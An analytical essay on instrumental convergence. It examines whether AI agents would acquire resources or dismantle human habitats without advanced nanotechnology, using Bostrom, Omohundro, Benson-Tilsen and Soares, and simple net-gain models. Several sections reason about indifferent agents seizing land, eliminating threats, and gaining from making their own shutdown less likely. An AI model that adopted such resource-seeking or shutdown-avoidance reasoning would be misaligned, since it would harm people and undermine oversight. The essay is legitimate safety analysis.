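# Graded fungibility and instrumental convergence without nanotechnology

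## The resource-acquisition argument and its assumption about technology

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would find many of the same means useful. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, rather than as a means to something else. Money, for example, is useful both to someone trying to cure malaria and to someone building a model railway.

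Since the 2000s, writers on the risks of AI have applied this reasoning to machines. A capable AI with almost any goal, they argue, would tend to gather energy, materials, computing power and money. It could destroy people in the process without bearing them any ill will, simply because they were in the way. Step by step, the argument goes like this:

1. A capable agent has some final goal and chooses its actions by how well they serve that goal.
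2. Nearly every goal takes resources, and an agent with more of them can usually achieve its goal more fully or more surely.
3. So the agent will tend to acquire resources, unless something in its goals or its situation counts against doing so.
4. People's land, air, water and bodies contain resources. An indifferent agent, meaning one whose final goals give no weight to what happens to people or their surroundings, has no reason of its own to leave them alone.

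The argument involves people only in its last step, which adds the premise that what they have is worth the effort of taking it and turning it into something the agent can use. This premise is easy to overlook when we talk as if all matter were interchangeable.

### Omohundro's chess robot and Bostrom's thesis

The argument's first well-known statement is Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), published the following year in the proceedings of the First AGI Conference. Omohundro used "drive" to mean a tendency that an AI will have unless something explicitly counteracts it. He wrote, "Almost any goal can be better accomplished by having more of these resources," referring to space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can still do work). Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, a wiki article for newcomers, takes that sentence as its central example.

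Omohundro's favourite illustration is a robot that cares only about winning chess games. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), the robot wants computing power to run its algorithms and money for chess books and tutors, which gives it a motive to break into computers and rob banks. He lists trade, manipulation, theft, domination and murder as ways to get resources that others hold. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of his conference presentation, he says that such systems do not start out caring whom they hurt. The example requires no exotic technology, since banks, computers and chess tutors already exist.

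From the start, though, Omohundro discussed the argument alongside exotic technology. At a Foresight Institute weekend on AI and nanotechnology in November 2007, he compared a rational AI to a machine that takes in energy and matter and produces expected utility (roughly, whatever the AI counts as success, weighted by how likely it is). He told the audience to think of AI and nanotechnology in tandem, because whichever came first would soon produce the other. Yet his examples of the drive for resources were stealing, fraud and breaking into banks. The abstract of his *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007) likewise puts atomically precise structures under a drive for efficiency, separate from the drive to acquire. The original argument therefore does not depend on turning any matter into anything else, though readers can easily mistake that idea for a premise because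 the two developed together.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the general claim in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), where he defines convergent instrumental values as those that, if attained, would make an agent more likely to succeed across a wide range of final goals and situations. He lists five: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, better thinking, better technology, and resources. He pairs this claim with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. Without that thesis, a critic could reply that a sufficiently intelligent machine would come to care about people on its own.

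In *AI prediction case study 5*, Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh split Omohundro's thesis into a weak claim and a strong one. They judge the weak claim, that a generic AI design *could* end up with these drives, nearly certain. The strong claim, that it very likely *would*, requires further assumptions, such as that the AI's goals are fairly simple and that it would sacrifice everything else to them. They also note that gathering resources is a problem only if the AI does it dangerously, and they consider it plausible but unproven that it would.

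Arbital has a more basic caution. To show that agents would converge on a strategy, we must show that it beats the alternatives, not just that it beats doing nothing. A $20,000 plane ticket will get you to San Francisco, but you should not buy it if someone else sells the ticket for $400. The argument therefore has to consider the resources each strategy uses from the start.

### "Made of atoms"

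The most quoted sentence in this literature comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, but "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else." It appears in *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, a book chapter published in 2008 but drafted by August 2006, before Omohundro's papers. The sentence's assumptions depend on the technology Yudkowsky had in mind.

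Molecular nanotechnology is a proposed kind of manufacturing that would build products by placing atoms or molecules precisely. Its best-known advocate, Eric Drexler, opened the first chapter of *Engines of Creation* (1986) by observing that coal and diamonds, or sand and computer chips, differ in how their atoms are arranged. Ordinary industry also rearranges atoms, but crudely, by cutting, stirring, baking and grinding. Foresight Institute's *Looking Forward* defines the molecular version as "thorough, inexpensive control of the structure of matter". In his Foresight talk, Omohundro summarised one of Drexler's designs, a tabletop machine weighing about a kilogram. It would run on acetone, air and 1.3 kilowatts of power, and make a kilogram of product an hour at about a dollar a kilogram. The product could be another such machine, and if every machine copied itself each hour, one would become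 nearly 17 million within a day. Even this design needs specific inputs, acetone and air. But if similar machines could use any material, a hillside, a lake and a human body would differ only in the chemical elements they supplied, and all of them could serve as raw material.

Yudkowsky's sentence comes from a passage about an AI that already has this technology, or some other equally fast means of building things. He writes that such an AI could repattern all the matter in the solar system, and that this kills us unless the AI takes account of the effect on living things. The remark about atoms there assumes that the AI has this capability. Yudkowsky later reused the sentence more generally. In the version that LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* quotes, it follows the observation that you need matter and energy whether you want a galaxy of happy beings or a lot of paperclips, with no mention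 of nanotechnology. Wanting matter is not enough to make human bodies worth taking, though a reader who meets the sentence there could reasonably think so. The agent also needs an easy way to use them and a reason to prefer them to the nearest rock.

### What Bostrom concedes

Bostrom is more careful about this than most people who cite him. Section 2.5 of his paper, on resource acquisition, begins by noting that people usually gather far more than they need to live. They do this partly for comfort, but Bostrom attributes much of it to social motives such as status, mates and influence. One might therefore suppose that a superintelligence with no social world to compete in would stop at a modest level, perhaps enough computing power to run its mind and a virtual reality.

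He rejects the supposition outright because a resource's value depends on what one can do with it, which depends on how far technology has come. He writes that "with mature technology" an agent could process matter, free energy, space and time "to serve almost any goal". These resources could become living things, faster or longer-running computation, simulated civilisations, backup systems or perimeter defences. He notes that such projects could easily use up more than one planet.

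Bostrom's other reason is that acquiring resources gets easier as technology matures. His example is von Neumann probes, spacecraft that build copies of themselves from whatever they find. One successful launch would be enough for the gradual colonisation of a large part of the observable universe, so the extra resources would be worth having even if each addition did the agent very little good. An agent that cared only about one small region of space could still use distant matter to defend that region or to compute better plans for it. An agent whose only goal was to make 32 paperclips could keep checking that it had made 32, and gather resources for more checks. Bostrom makes this last case conditional on acquisition having no relevant drawback for the agent.

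A footnote about discounting shows how much hangs on cost. Could an agent that values the future less than the present eventually lose interest in expanding? Bostrom says no, because the future cost shrinks along with the future benefit. In symbols, suppose a probe that the agent launches at time *t* costs *c* and brings in resources worth *v* after a delay *d*, and the agent discounts at rate *r*. Seen from today, the launch is worth

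e⁻ʳᵗ (v·e⁻ʳᵈ − c).

The factor in front is always positive, so the launch is worthwhile whenever v·e⁻ʳᵈ is greater than *c*, however long it is postponed. For a self-copying probe, *c* is tiny compared with the return, so nearly any *v* is large enough. A mine, a power station or a war might or might not meet the condition.

Bostrom concedes that some agents can't acquire resources without using up much of what they have, or can't turn raw matter and energy into equipment they can use. Such agents, he writes, "may often find it not cost-effective" to spend anything they now have on getting more. He thinks either limitation may be enough. An agent might easily get hold of a mountain but have no good way to use it, or know how to use it but have too few resources to obtain it. He extends the doubt to agents competing with others of similar power, since rivals may already hold everything within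 reach.

Taken at face value, this concedes too much. People have never had mature technology in Bostrom's sense, yet they invest in growth all the time by clearing fields, digging mines and building second factories. His opening remarks about human accumulation support the same point. "May often" leaves room for such cases, but the section describes only the extremes: an agent with near-perfect technology that expands without limit, and an agent without it that may not expand at all. Any AI that people build in the foreseeable future would start somewhere between the two, able to convert some resources into others, but only with effort and time. How much of the argument holds for such an AI is an open question, and the answer depends on how fungible (interchangeable) its resources are.

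One can object that the gap is temporary because a superintelligence might invent the technology it needs. Bostrom includes better technology in his list of convergent goals, and he names molecular nanotechnology, or something still more capable, as useful for an extremely wide range of ends. But a reason to want a technology does not make it possible, and Bostrom himself lists excessive development cost among the reasons an agent might not pursue one. Umbrello and Baum (2018), in *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology*, wrote that atomically precise manufacturing did not exist and might not be feasible. Drexler, quoted in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, said that assemblers, his molecular building machines, "will not be able to build everything that could exist". In the forum post *For FAI*, a writer who devises novel arrangements of atoms for a living compares the task to making Lego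 structures by shaking the bin blindfolded, and doubts that intelligence is the only missing ingredient. These points don't show that the technology is impossible, but they make it unwise to rest the whole argument on it, particularly since the chess robot didn't need it.

The Arbital article also relies on this assumption when it rejects the idea that an AI that wants paperclips might do best by trading with people and respecting their property. It argues that trade could not yield 10⁵⁵ paperclips, whereas unrestrained expansion could. But that figure assumes that the AI can turn most of the mass and energy of the reachable stars into paperclips. Without that ability, the AI would gain far less by ignoring property rights. Trade might still be the worse option, but someone would have to redo the comparison with realistic figures.

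### Six different conclusions

The argument contains at least six claims that depend on different assumptions about technology, though people tend to hear it as a single claim that ends in extinction.

- *Some acquisition.* The agent ends up with more resources than it began with. This requires only that some purchase, theft or construction project returns more than it costs.
- *Very large acquisition.* The agent gathers resources on the scale of a national economy or a planet. Returns have to stay above costs long after the cheap opportunities have run out.
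- *Disempowerment.* People lastingly lose the ability to decide what happens to them and their world, whether or not they die. The agent needs control of enough money, industry or force, and need not turn anything human into anything else.
- *Incidental habitat destruction.* Places become unlivable for people as a by-product of the agent's other activity. The agent has to operate on a large enough scale, but it need have no use for the people or for what they are made of.
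- *Dismantling of bodies and the biosphere.* The agent takes living things apart for their matter or energy. They have to be worth the trouble, compared with everything else within reach.
- *Extinction.* Everyone dies, by whatever route.

Dismantling people depends most on advanced conversion, and it is the outcome Yudkowsky's remark describes. But humans could go extinct without being dismantled, because their surroundings could fail or an agent could kill them as a threat. Bostrom notes that an agent trying to calculate the decimals of pi would have reason to eliminate threats to itself as well as to gather matter. In his account, the agent would turn on people if it expected to get more decimals by destroying humanity than by continuing to cooperate with humans. That depends partly on what the agent could make from a world without people, and what resources this would take.

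## Total interchangeability, partial interchangeability and broad usefulness

A lake, a power station or a town can be valuable to an agent for what the agent could turn it into, or for the range of purposes it would serve unchanged. The word "fungible" tends to blur this distinction. Yudkowsky's remark about atoms depends on what an agent could turn a thing into, whereas resource acquisition mostly depends on how many purposes the thing would serve as it is.

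### Two meanings of "fungible"

In economics and law, goods are fungible when any unit will do as well as any other. Someone who lends you a $100 bill won't mind getting back twenty fives. Gravel is fungible in this sense, since a builder can swap one lorryload for another, but it has few uses outside construction. Discussions of AI also use the word for converting one kind of thing into another. Gravel would be fungible in this broader sense if an agent could turn it into computer chips. The extreme case is total fungibility, the assumption that an agent can turn any matter or energy into whatever it needs with negligible effort or loss.

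A resource is broadly useful if it helps with many different final goals, whether or not it can be turned into anything else. Electricity can run a hospital, a chess computer or a paperclip factory, but it cannot be turned into iron. Suppose that making a tonne of iron takes 4 megawatt-hours of electricity and 2 tonnes of ore. An agent with 400 megawatt-hours and 100 tonnes of ore can make 50 tonnes of iron, which uses half its electricity. It cannot make more iron with the other half until it finds more ore, but it can still use that electricity to run computers, or sell it.

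Some things are broadly useful without being converted into anything else. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an example from computer vision: networks that process images reliably learn to detect edges, which suggests that edge detection helps with many visual tasks.

Human industry runs on particular materials too. *Wouldn't AI only care about the digital realm?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, points out that people dig giant pit mines because they want things made of metal, although evolution gave them no particular feelings about what lies a hundred metres down. They also make silage (fermented grass) to feed the cattle they eat, and build chemical plants to make plastic that other factories turn into spoons. The page argues that an AI with no love of the physical world would likewise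 want matter and energy to build and cool more computers, and to make probes that collect further resources. This is persuasive as far as it goes, and it doesn't require every material to be convertible into every product, since people can make metal from ore and beef from grass without being able to make beef from ore.

Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, expresses broad usefulness mathematically. He describes an agent's position by the set of lotteries it can choose from, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome. More money, energy or computing power might widen that set in every direction, so that the agent could still choose any lottery it could before, as well as all the slightly different ones around it. Tarsney proves that an expected utility maximiser with randomly generated goals will choose the wider set with probability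 1.

The proof starts from the best lottery in the narrower set. With the wider set, the agent can shift a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more, which leaves it better off unless it likes every outcome equally. It will also accept a small enough risk to reach the wider set. The proof doesn't require that energy can be turned into matter. Tarsney warns, however, that the assumption that generic resources help with every end is a considerable idealisation, and that most real choices close off some possibilities while opening others.

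*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) states the limits of such results more explicitly. Extra options cannot lower the best result an agent can achieve if they are free to acquire and leave its existing options unchanged. In practice, acquiring them takes time, can change the agent's surroundings and may provoke a response. A broadly useful resource is therefore worth getting only if its benefits outweigh these drawbacks.

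### A simple measure of partial conversion

Graded fungibility is a working term for interchangeability that comes in degrees. The model below is a simple one, devised for illustration rather than drawn from the literature. It uses four quantities:

- the yield *y*, which is how much useful output the agent gets from each unit of the source;
- the up-front cost *c* of converting each unit;
- the delay *T*, in years, before the output arrives;
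- the discount rate *r*, which is how fast output loses value to the agent the longer it has to wait.

The net gain per unit of source is

G = y·e⁻ʳᵀ − c.

The factor e⁻ʳᵀ discounts the output for the wait, and the conversion is better than doing nothing if *G* is positive. Output and cost must be in the same units, but the source can be in different ones. For example, an agent might measure the source in tonnes of rock and the output in tonnes of iron, and express the cost as the tonnes of iron it could have obtained for the same outlay.

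Suppose a tonne of rock yields 0.3 tonnes of iron after five years, and extracting the iron takes resources worth 0.1 tonnes of iron today. The results are as follows.

| Discount rate *r* (a year) | Value today of 0.3 tonnes in five years | Net gain *G* |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.30 | +0.20 |
| 10% | 0.18 | +0.08 |
| 22% | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| 25% | 0.09 | −0.01 |

An agent should dig if it discounts at 10% a year but not if it discounts at 25%, even though the rock, the machines and the price are the same. The break-even rate is ln(y/c)/T, or about 22% here. At a discount rate of 10%, the same conversion would stay worthwhile until the delay reached about 11 years. If the cost is greater than the yield, the conversion is not worthwhile, however patient the agent is.

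Total fungibility is the special case in which *c* and *T* are close to zero and the yield is as high as the source's mass or energy allows. The discount rate then makes no difference because there is effectively no delay, so patient and impatient agents behave alike. Bostrom's concession is that *G* may be negative for agents without advanced technology. But *G* varies by source, so an agent that has no use for a granite hill may still gain a lot from a copper mine.

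Most products take several conversions, and the losses compound. If three steps each keep 60% of the useful material, the overall yield is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 0.22, and the delays add up. An agent will therefore tend to prefer sources already close to what it wants, choosing scrap metal over ore and ore over ordinary rock. A factory that already makes what the agent wants is closer still. Arbital notes that a paperclip maximiser wouldn't necessarily tear apart a working paperclip factory for resources, at least until the factory had made all the paperclips it was going to make. In the formula, the lost paperclips belong in *c*, along with the price of the source, any guards the agent has to get past and any retaliation it expects.

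An agent's discount rate can reflect the risk of being shut down as well as ordinary impatience. Suppose a mine's output is worthless to an agent that is shut down before the output arrives, and shutdown comes at a steady rate of 15% a year, or about a 14% chance in any given year. An agent that otherwise discounts at 10% should then evaluate the project at 25%, and leave the rock in the ground. It would also gain from making shutdown less likely, if it could do so with few resources. Neither conclusion holds if the mine would keep serving the agent's goal after the agent was shut down. A deadline has a more abrupt effect, since iron that takes five years to produce is useless for a task due in three.

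Evidence about the time preferences of current AI systems is thin. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave language models a questionnaire that offers smaller rewards sooner or larger ones later. The models discounted the future about three to eight times less steeply than people do, but not consistently. Reasoning step by step made a model with 4 billion parameters more impatient and one with 8 billion more patient.

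The researchers also asked models to choose between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years, with a deadline of one to five years that only the smaller sum could meet. The study's main model, which has 4 billion parameters, chose the larger sum about half the time, depending mainly on the position of the options. Several frontier models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and o3, chose correctly at least 95% of the time. So a capable model can take a deadline into account, but we can't infer from choices about hypothetical sums of money what *r* to use for an agent running a mine.

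### When better uses come first

A positive net gain means that converting the source is better than leaving it alone, but the agent may still have a better use for the same machines, as with the overpriced plane ticket to San Francisco.

Suppose an agent has 1,000 hours of machine time. Rock gives the net gain of 0.08 per tonne worked out above and takes four hours a tonne to process. Scrap metal gives only 0.05 per tonne but takes one hour. In the time available, the agent could process 250 tonnes of rock for a gain of 20, or 1,000 tonnes of scrap for a gain of 50. It should start with the scrap, even though rock has the higher net gain per tonne, and process rock only when the scrap runs out or it has machines to spare. In general, the agent should compare net gain per unit of whatever is scarce, which might be machine time, skilled labour, electricity or its own attention.

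The economist David Ricardo, in *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817), described the same pattern in farming. He imagined three grades of land that return 100, 90 and 80 quarters (an old measure of volume) of corn on equal amounts of capital. A second investment in the best land might return another 85. Farmers with enough capital for three investments would put two into the best land and one into the middling land. The poorest land would go uncultivated until there was capital for a fourth investment, although it would return 80 quarters after feeding the people who worked it.

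How long the farmers leave people on the poorest land alone depends on how fast the farmers' capital grows and how soon the better opportunities run out. An agent that keeps building machines will work its way down the list until *G* reaches zero, either because yields fall or because costs rise. In the rock example, an agent that discounts at 10% would keep digging until the cost rose from 0.10 to about 0.18 tonnes of iron per tonne of rock. Capacity limits therefore affect the order and timing of what an agent takes. Whether it ever reaches a given source depends on the net gain from that source and on whether a better project keeps absorbing its capacity.

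Under total fungibility, converting matter would take almost no effort or machine time, so an agent would have little reason to use up scrap before starting on a hill. People who picture an AI consuming everything at once are often assuming unlimited capacity as well as perfect conversion.

### Taking a place without converting its matter

The examples so far have concerned what an agent could make out of a source. Land also has another kind of value, which Ricardo distinguished from this one. Adam Smith had written that demand for timber caused people to pay rent for forests in Norway. Ricardo objected that the payer was buying the trees, which he could cut down and sell at a profit. If the payer later paid the landlord to use the bare ground for growing more timber, that would be rent in the strict sense. Payments for coal mines and stone quarries were likewise payments for what the buyer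 could remove.

Alfred Marshall argued in *Principles of Economics* (1890) that the fundamental attribute of land is its extension, or the space it provides. Whoever has the right to use a plot controls a certain part of the Earth's surface, at a certain distance from other things and people, and receives what Marshall called an "annuity" of sunlight, air and rain, over which people have little control. He contrasted this with the soil, which farmers had been altering for centuries.

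Machines can use the things on Marshall's list too. An agent can build a warehouse on a meadow because the meadow is near a port, clear it for a power line, or cover it with solar panels. The panels convert sunlight but leave the soil underneath as soil. The people and animals that depended on the meadow still lose much of it, because the same square metre cannot hold both a crop and a warehouse, and light that a panel absorbs does not reach the grass. An agent can therefore harm a habitat without turning the habitat's atoms into anything. The relevant yield is what the agent gets from the space and sunlight, and the soil could be worthless to it.

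A place also goes on paying, so its value takes a slightly different sum. If it gives *a* units of output a year without end, starting after a delay *T*, then the net gain is

G = (a/r)·e⁻ʳᵀ − c.

Suppose a plot requires the same 0.1 units up front as before and yields 0.05 units a year, starting in two years. It takes six years of production to match the 0.3 units from a tonne of rock. But its net gain is about +0.31 at a discount rate of 10%, and still about +0.02 at 25%, where the rock made a small loss. These figures are invented, and a plot with a smaller yearly return would fail the test, but they show that an agent with no use for a place's matter could want the place itself.

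An agent might not want the land where people live. Ricardo pointed out that nobody pays for land while equally good land is free, and an agent that needs only room and sunlight could start with deserts. But inhabited land tends to have roads, water, power lines and ports nearby, and an agent that depends on human industry has reason to be near that industry. Which consideration matters more depends on the scale of the activity and on what people can do to defend their land, which the formula includes only as part of *c*.

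### The weak premise and the strong premise

The resource-acquisition argument might assume a weak premise, that an agent can obtain *enough* broadly useful resources at a net gain, or a strong one, that it can convert *all* matter into something it needs at a net gain. A few sources that yield a net gain can establish the weak premise, but the strong premise is false if there is a single kind of rock that the agent can't convert at a net gain. Even the strong premise doesn't require total fungibility, because a conversion that is slow and uses many resources can still yield a net gain.

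How much is "enough" depends on the conclusion. The table takes the six conclusions from the opening section and assumes an indifferent agent.

| Conclusion | What the weak premise could support | What the strong premise would add |
|---|---|---|
| Some acquisition | All of it; one profitable source will do | Nothing necessary |
| Very large acquisition | All of it, if net gains continue after the cheap sources run out | A far larger stock of matter to draw on |
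| Disempowerment | All of it, if the resources give the agent control over money, industry or force | More resources, though control doesn't require them |
| Incidental habitat destruction | All of it, if the agent occupies or alters enough of the places people need | More reasons to disturb those places |
| Dismantling of bodies and the biosphere | Only living things whose matter repays the effort, such as timber trees | A reason to dismantle the rest, once nothing better is competing for the machines |
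| Extinction | Death from ruined surroundings, or killing to remove a threat | Death by dismantling |

The weak premise therefore supports most of the items on the list, but only when combined with extra conditions about scale and control. Those conditions are factual claims, and the existence of a profitable mine doesn't establish them.

David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that writers move from claiming that power would help with a wide range of goals to claiming that a wide range of agents would pursue it. They then need the further claim that these agents would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad says he has many uses for money but wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. The weak and strong premises both concern what an agent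 could gain, so neither shows that it would accept the harm involved.

The bank example is less persuasive for an indifferent agent, and Thorstad's remaining doubt is whether anyone will build one. He accepts that AI systems will sometimes learn goals their designers didn't intend, but he argues that the known examples are far from catastrophic and that many involve very simple systems. He also reports that GPT-4o, asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, refused and gave sensible moral reasons. A chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence about how an agent would act with access to real resources. But Thorstad is right that the degree of acquisition needs its own argument, even for an indifferent agent, because a net gain from a second factory doesn't imply that the agent will want the whole planet.

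According to Arbital, an agent would use everything if, for every plan it could adopt, there were a better plan that used one more joule of energy. A paperclip maximiser always has a use for more energy, but it can still fail to meet this condition. If collecting the next joule takes two joules, the plan that includes it is worse. With partial conversion, this can happen long before the energy runs out.

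Taking people apart for their matter is also a much narrower strategy than acquiring resources. According to Arbital, "acquire resources" is hard to beat as general advice, but "acquire resources by mining them using pickaxes" probably has a better alternative. Dismantling people probably does too. Even if the strong premise were true, an agent with limited machines would have reason to dismantle people for their matter only after its better sources had run out.

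## What the formal models assume about converting resources

An agent that moved from scrap metal to ore to ordinary rock would eventually have to decide what to do about the places where people live. Some researchers have modelled this decision mathematically, which lets us check how much resource conversion the argument needs. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) built the most relevant model, in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, to test Omohundro's claims. They were partly answering the physicist Frank Tipler, who had argued that powerful agents would leave humanity alone because resources are so abundant.

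### Regions, resources and indifference

The model divides the universe into a finite number of regions, which might include the surface of the Earth and the asteroid belt. At each time step, the agent chooses an action for every region, and each region's next state depends on that action and its current state.

The agent also has a pool of resources. It allocates some of them to each region, and the actions it can take there depend on what it has allocated. If it allocates a set of resources *P* to a region in state *s* and takes action *a* there, it gets back the set *F*(*P*, *a*, *s*), where *F* is the *resource transition function*. At the next step, its pool contains everything it got back, plus anything it kept in reserve.

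Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model does not require total fungibility. They define resources broadly enough to include machines and techniques, so an action that turns ore and electricity into iron, for example, might be available only to an agent that has a furnace. The same agent might have no way to get anything from granite.

The agent assigns a utility to the final state of each region and tries to maximize the total. It is *indifferent* to a region if every state of that region has the same utility. An agent that wanted only to maximize the number of paperclips in the asteroid belt would be indifferent to the Earth. It would act on Earth only to get resources for use in the belt.

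### Cheap lunches and three theorems

An action is *null* if everything it brings back, *F*(*P*, *a*, *s*), was already in *P*. It *preserves resources* if it brings back everything in *P*, with or without something extra. A *cheap lunch* is a plan for one region in which every action preserves resources and at least one brings back something new. For example, taking a bucket to a well and returning with both the bucket and some water is a cheap lunch. A lunch is *compatible* with the agent's plans for other regions if it uses only resources that those plans leave spare.

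If an agent is indifferent to a region and has an optimal plan with a compatible cheap lunch there, then at least one of its optimal plans takes something from the region (Theorem 1). If the original plan already does, the theorem holds. If it doesn't, the agent can add the lunch to it. The lunch uses only spare resources and returns them at every step, so the agent can carry out the rest of the plan as before, and every other region ends up in the same state. The agent doesn't care how this region ends up, so the new plan is as good as the original and therefore also optimal.

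This shows only that the agent loses nothing by taking the lunch. Theorem 2 shows when it has a reason to do so. Let *u* be the best result the agent can achieve in the other regions without taking anything from this one. If the proceeds of a compatible cheap lunch would let it achieve more than *u*, then *every* optimal plan takes something from the region. This is because a plan that takes nothing achieves at most *u* elsewhere, a plan that includes the lunch achieves more, and the region itself is worth the same to the agent either way.

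Theorem 3 covers agents that care about the region, but not very much. Suppose the difference between the region's best and worst states is worth at most Δ to the agent. If the lunch would improve the result elsewhere by more than Δ, every optimal plan still takes something from the region. Even if taking the lunch left the region in its worst state, the agent would lose at most Δ there and gain more than Δ elsewhere.

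The key premise of Theorems 2 and 3 is that acting in the region yields resources the agent can use elsewhere. One usable resource is enough. If a forest supplies timber the agent needs, the premise can hold even if the agent has no use for the soil, the insects or the people who live there. The theorems therefore require something like the weak premise, that the agent can get enough resources at a net gain, but not the strong premise about all matter, let alone total fungibility.

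### Where slow conversion fits badly

The definition of a cheap lunch suits quick conversions better than slow ones. Benson-Tilsen and Soares intend it to cover actions that eventually return the resources they use, such as making solar panels, which takes a lot of energy at first and returns it later. But their definition requires every action to preserve resources, and making a panel doesn't. Suppose an agent has 10 units of energy, and a panel takes 6 units to make and returns 1 unit a year for 20 years. After the first step, the agent has a panel but only 4 units of energy. The plan therefore isn't a cheap lunch, although it returns more than three times the energy it uses.

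The gap matters because the proof of Theorem 1 relies on the rest of the agent's plan going ahead undisturbed. If the agent needs 8 units elsewhere this year, it can't also make the panel. Mines, factories and power stations also use up resources before they return any.

One repair is to make the time steps longer. If a step lasted ten years, the agent would put in 6 units and get back 10 within a single step, but it would also have to wait ten years between decisions everywhere else. Another is to compare whole plans instead of looking for cheap lunches. If the best plan that includes the panel beats the best plan that takes nothing from the region, then every optimal plan takes something. This is true however slow the panel is, but only because of what "optimal" means, and someone still has to work out which plan is better, a calculation that cheap lunches let us skip.

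Delay also doesn't matter to the agent in this model, because only the final state counts. A mine that yields its resources in 5 years is no better than one that takes 5,000, provided the agent ends up with the same result. In the net-gain formula, this amounts to a discount rate of zero. Delay does matter for some goals. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow imagines an agent whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. It has no reason to hoard resources or develop advanced technology, since that would delay the milk. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, a 2024 working paper, Thorstad restates the model with utility added up over every time step, so that waiting would lower the total.

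The theorems' conclusion is also weaker than it may sound. They guarantee one action that brings in something new, and buying a tonne of copper from a willing seller would qualify. Benson-Tilsen and Soares go further when they write that an indifferent AI will strip a region "whenever doing so yields net resources". To get from taking something to stripping the region, we need each further acquisition to yield more resources than it uses and each further resource to remain useful. Theorem 2 doesn't establish either, because it compares taking something with taking nothing.

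They also argue that plentiful resources elsewhere wouldn't protect the Earth. Anyone claiming that an agent would leave us alone would have to show that stripping the Earth *as well* uses more resources than it yields, which they find implausible given how much energy sunlight and living matter provide. This is correct if the agent has spare capacity. If all its machines are busy in the asteroid belt, however, using them to strip the Earth isn't compatible with its plans, and the theorems don't apply until some machines are free.

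### Burning bits at a price

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate their results with a toy world called the Bit Universe. Every region contains *m* bits, each of which is 0, 1 or X (disorder). At each step, the agent can *burn* up to one bit in each region, which gives it a unit of energy and permanently turns the bit into an X. It can also spend a unit of energy to flip a bit between 0 and 1. Its utility is the number of 1s, with a different weight for each region.

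Suppose people live in region *h*, which has a weight of zero, and the other regions have positive weights. If those other regions start with at least *m* zeros in total, every optimal plan burns all or all but one of the bits in *h*. Suppose a plan leaves two bits in *h* unburned. If a 0 remains elsewhere, the agent could burn one of the two and use the energy to turn that 0 into a 1, so the plan wasn't optimal. If no 0s remain elsewhere, the agent must have burned at least one bit outside *h*, because *h* supplied at most *m* − 2 units of energy and there were at least *m* zeros to change. The agent would have done better to save that bit by burning one of the two spare bits instead, and to burn the other if it needed energy to make the saved bit a 1.

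Giving *h* a positive weight doesn't make it safe, because the agent then turns some of *h*'s bits into 1s and burns the rest, leaving at most one 0. If the people in *h* liked a particular pattern of 0s and 1s, they lose it either way.

*Walkthrough of ‘Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals’*, a forum post that explains the paper, originally described the paper as a proof of instrumental convergence. A commenter objected that the hypothesis can't be proved mathematically. In the commenter's view, researchers can only build toy models in which it holds, then ask how sensitive the result is to changes in the model and how closely the model resembles reality. The commenter still expected the result to be robust.

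In the original Bit Universe, burning a bit takes no energy and yields 1 unit. A change directly relevant to partial conversion is to suppose that burning a bit takes *c* units, so the net gain is 1 − *c*. The table shows what happens to a region of 1,000 bits that the agent doesn't care about.

| Cost of burning a bit | Net energy per bit | Bits the agent burns for each change elsewhere | Bits it burns to make 50 changes |
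|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 2 | 100 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 10 | 500 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 20 | 1,000 |
| 1.1 | −0.10 | None; burning loses energy | None |

If there are plenty of useful changes to make elsewhere, the agent strips the region whenever the cost is below 1. At a cost of 0.9, it still uses up all 1,000 bits, although it gets only 100 changes from them instead of the 1,000 it would get at zero cost. At 1.1, it leaves the region alone. Poor conversion therefore protects the region only when the cost is above 1. When the cost is just below 1, the agent does ten or twenty times as much damage per change as it would at zero cost.

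The effect is clearer for an agent with a limited goal. An agent that wants only 50 changes would take 5% of the region if burning used up none of the resources it released, but half the region if burning used up 90% of them. This is worrying because it suggests that an inefficient AI would not necessarily be gentler.

Other details can weaken the result. If burning a bit takes 0.9 units of energy, an agent that starts with less can't begin. The agent can burn only one bit per step, so with a limit of 300 steps it can burn at most 300 of the region's bits. The energy required can also vary within a region. If it ranges evenly from 0 to 2 units per bit, the agent burns the half of the bits that require less energy, for a total of 250 changes, and leaves the rest. Real places are more like this, with some deposits worth extracting and a lot of rock that isn't. Whether people could live on what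 remained would depend on whether it included what they needed.

When the conversion cost *c* is higher, the agent also needs less concern for *h* to spare what it values there. Suppose each 1 in *h* is worth *w* to the agent, and each 1 elsewhere is worth 1. Burning a 1 in *h* loses *w* and gains 1 − *c*. If *c* is 0, the agent spares the 1s in *h* only if it values them at least as highly as those elsewhere. If *c* is 0.9, any *w* above 0.1 is enough. But the agent would still burn the 0s in *h*, which it doesn't value, while it had changes to make elsewhere, so its concern protects only the features of the region that it values.

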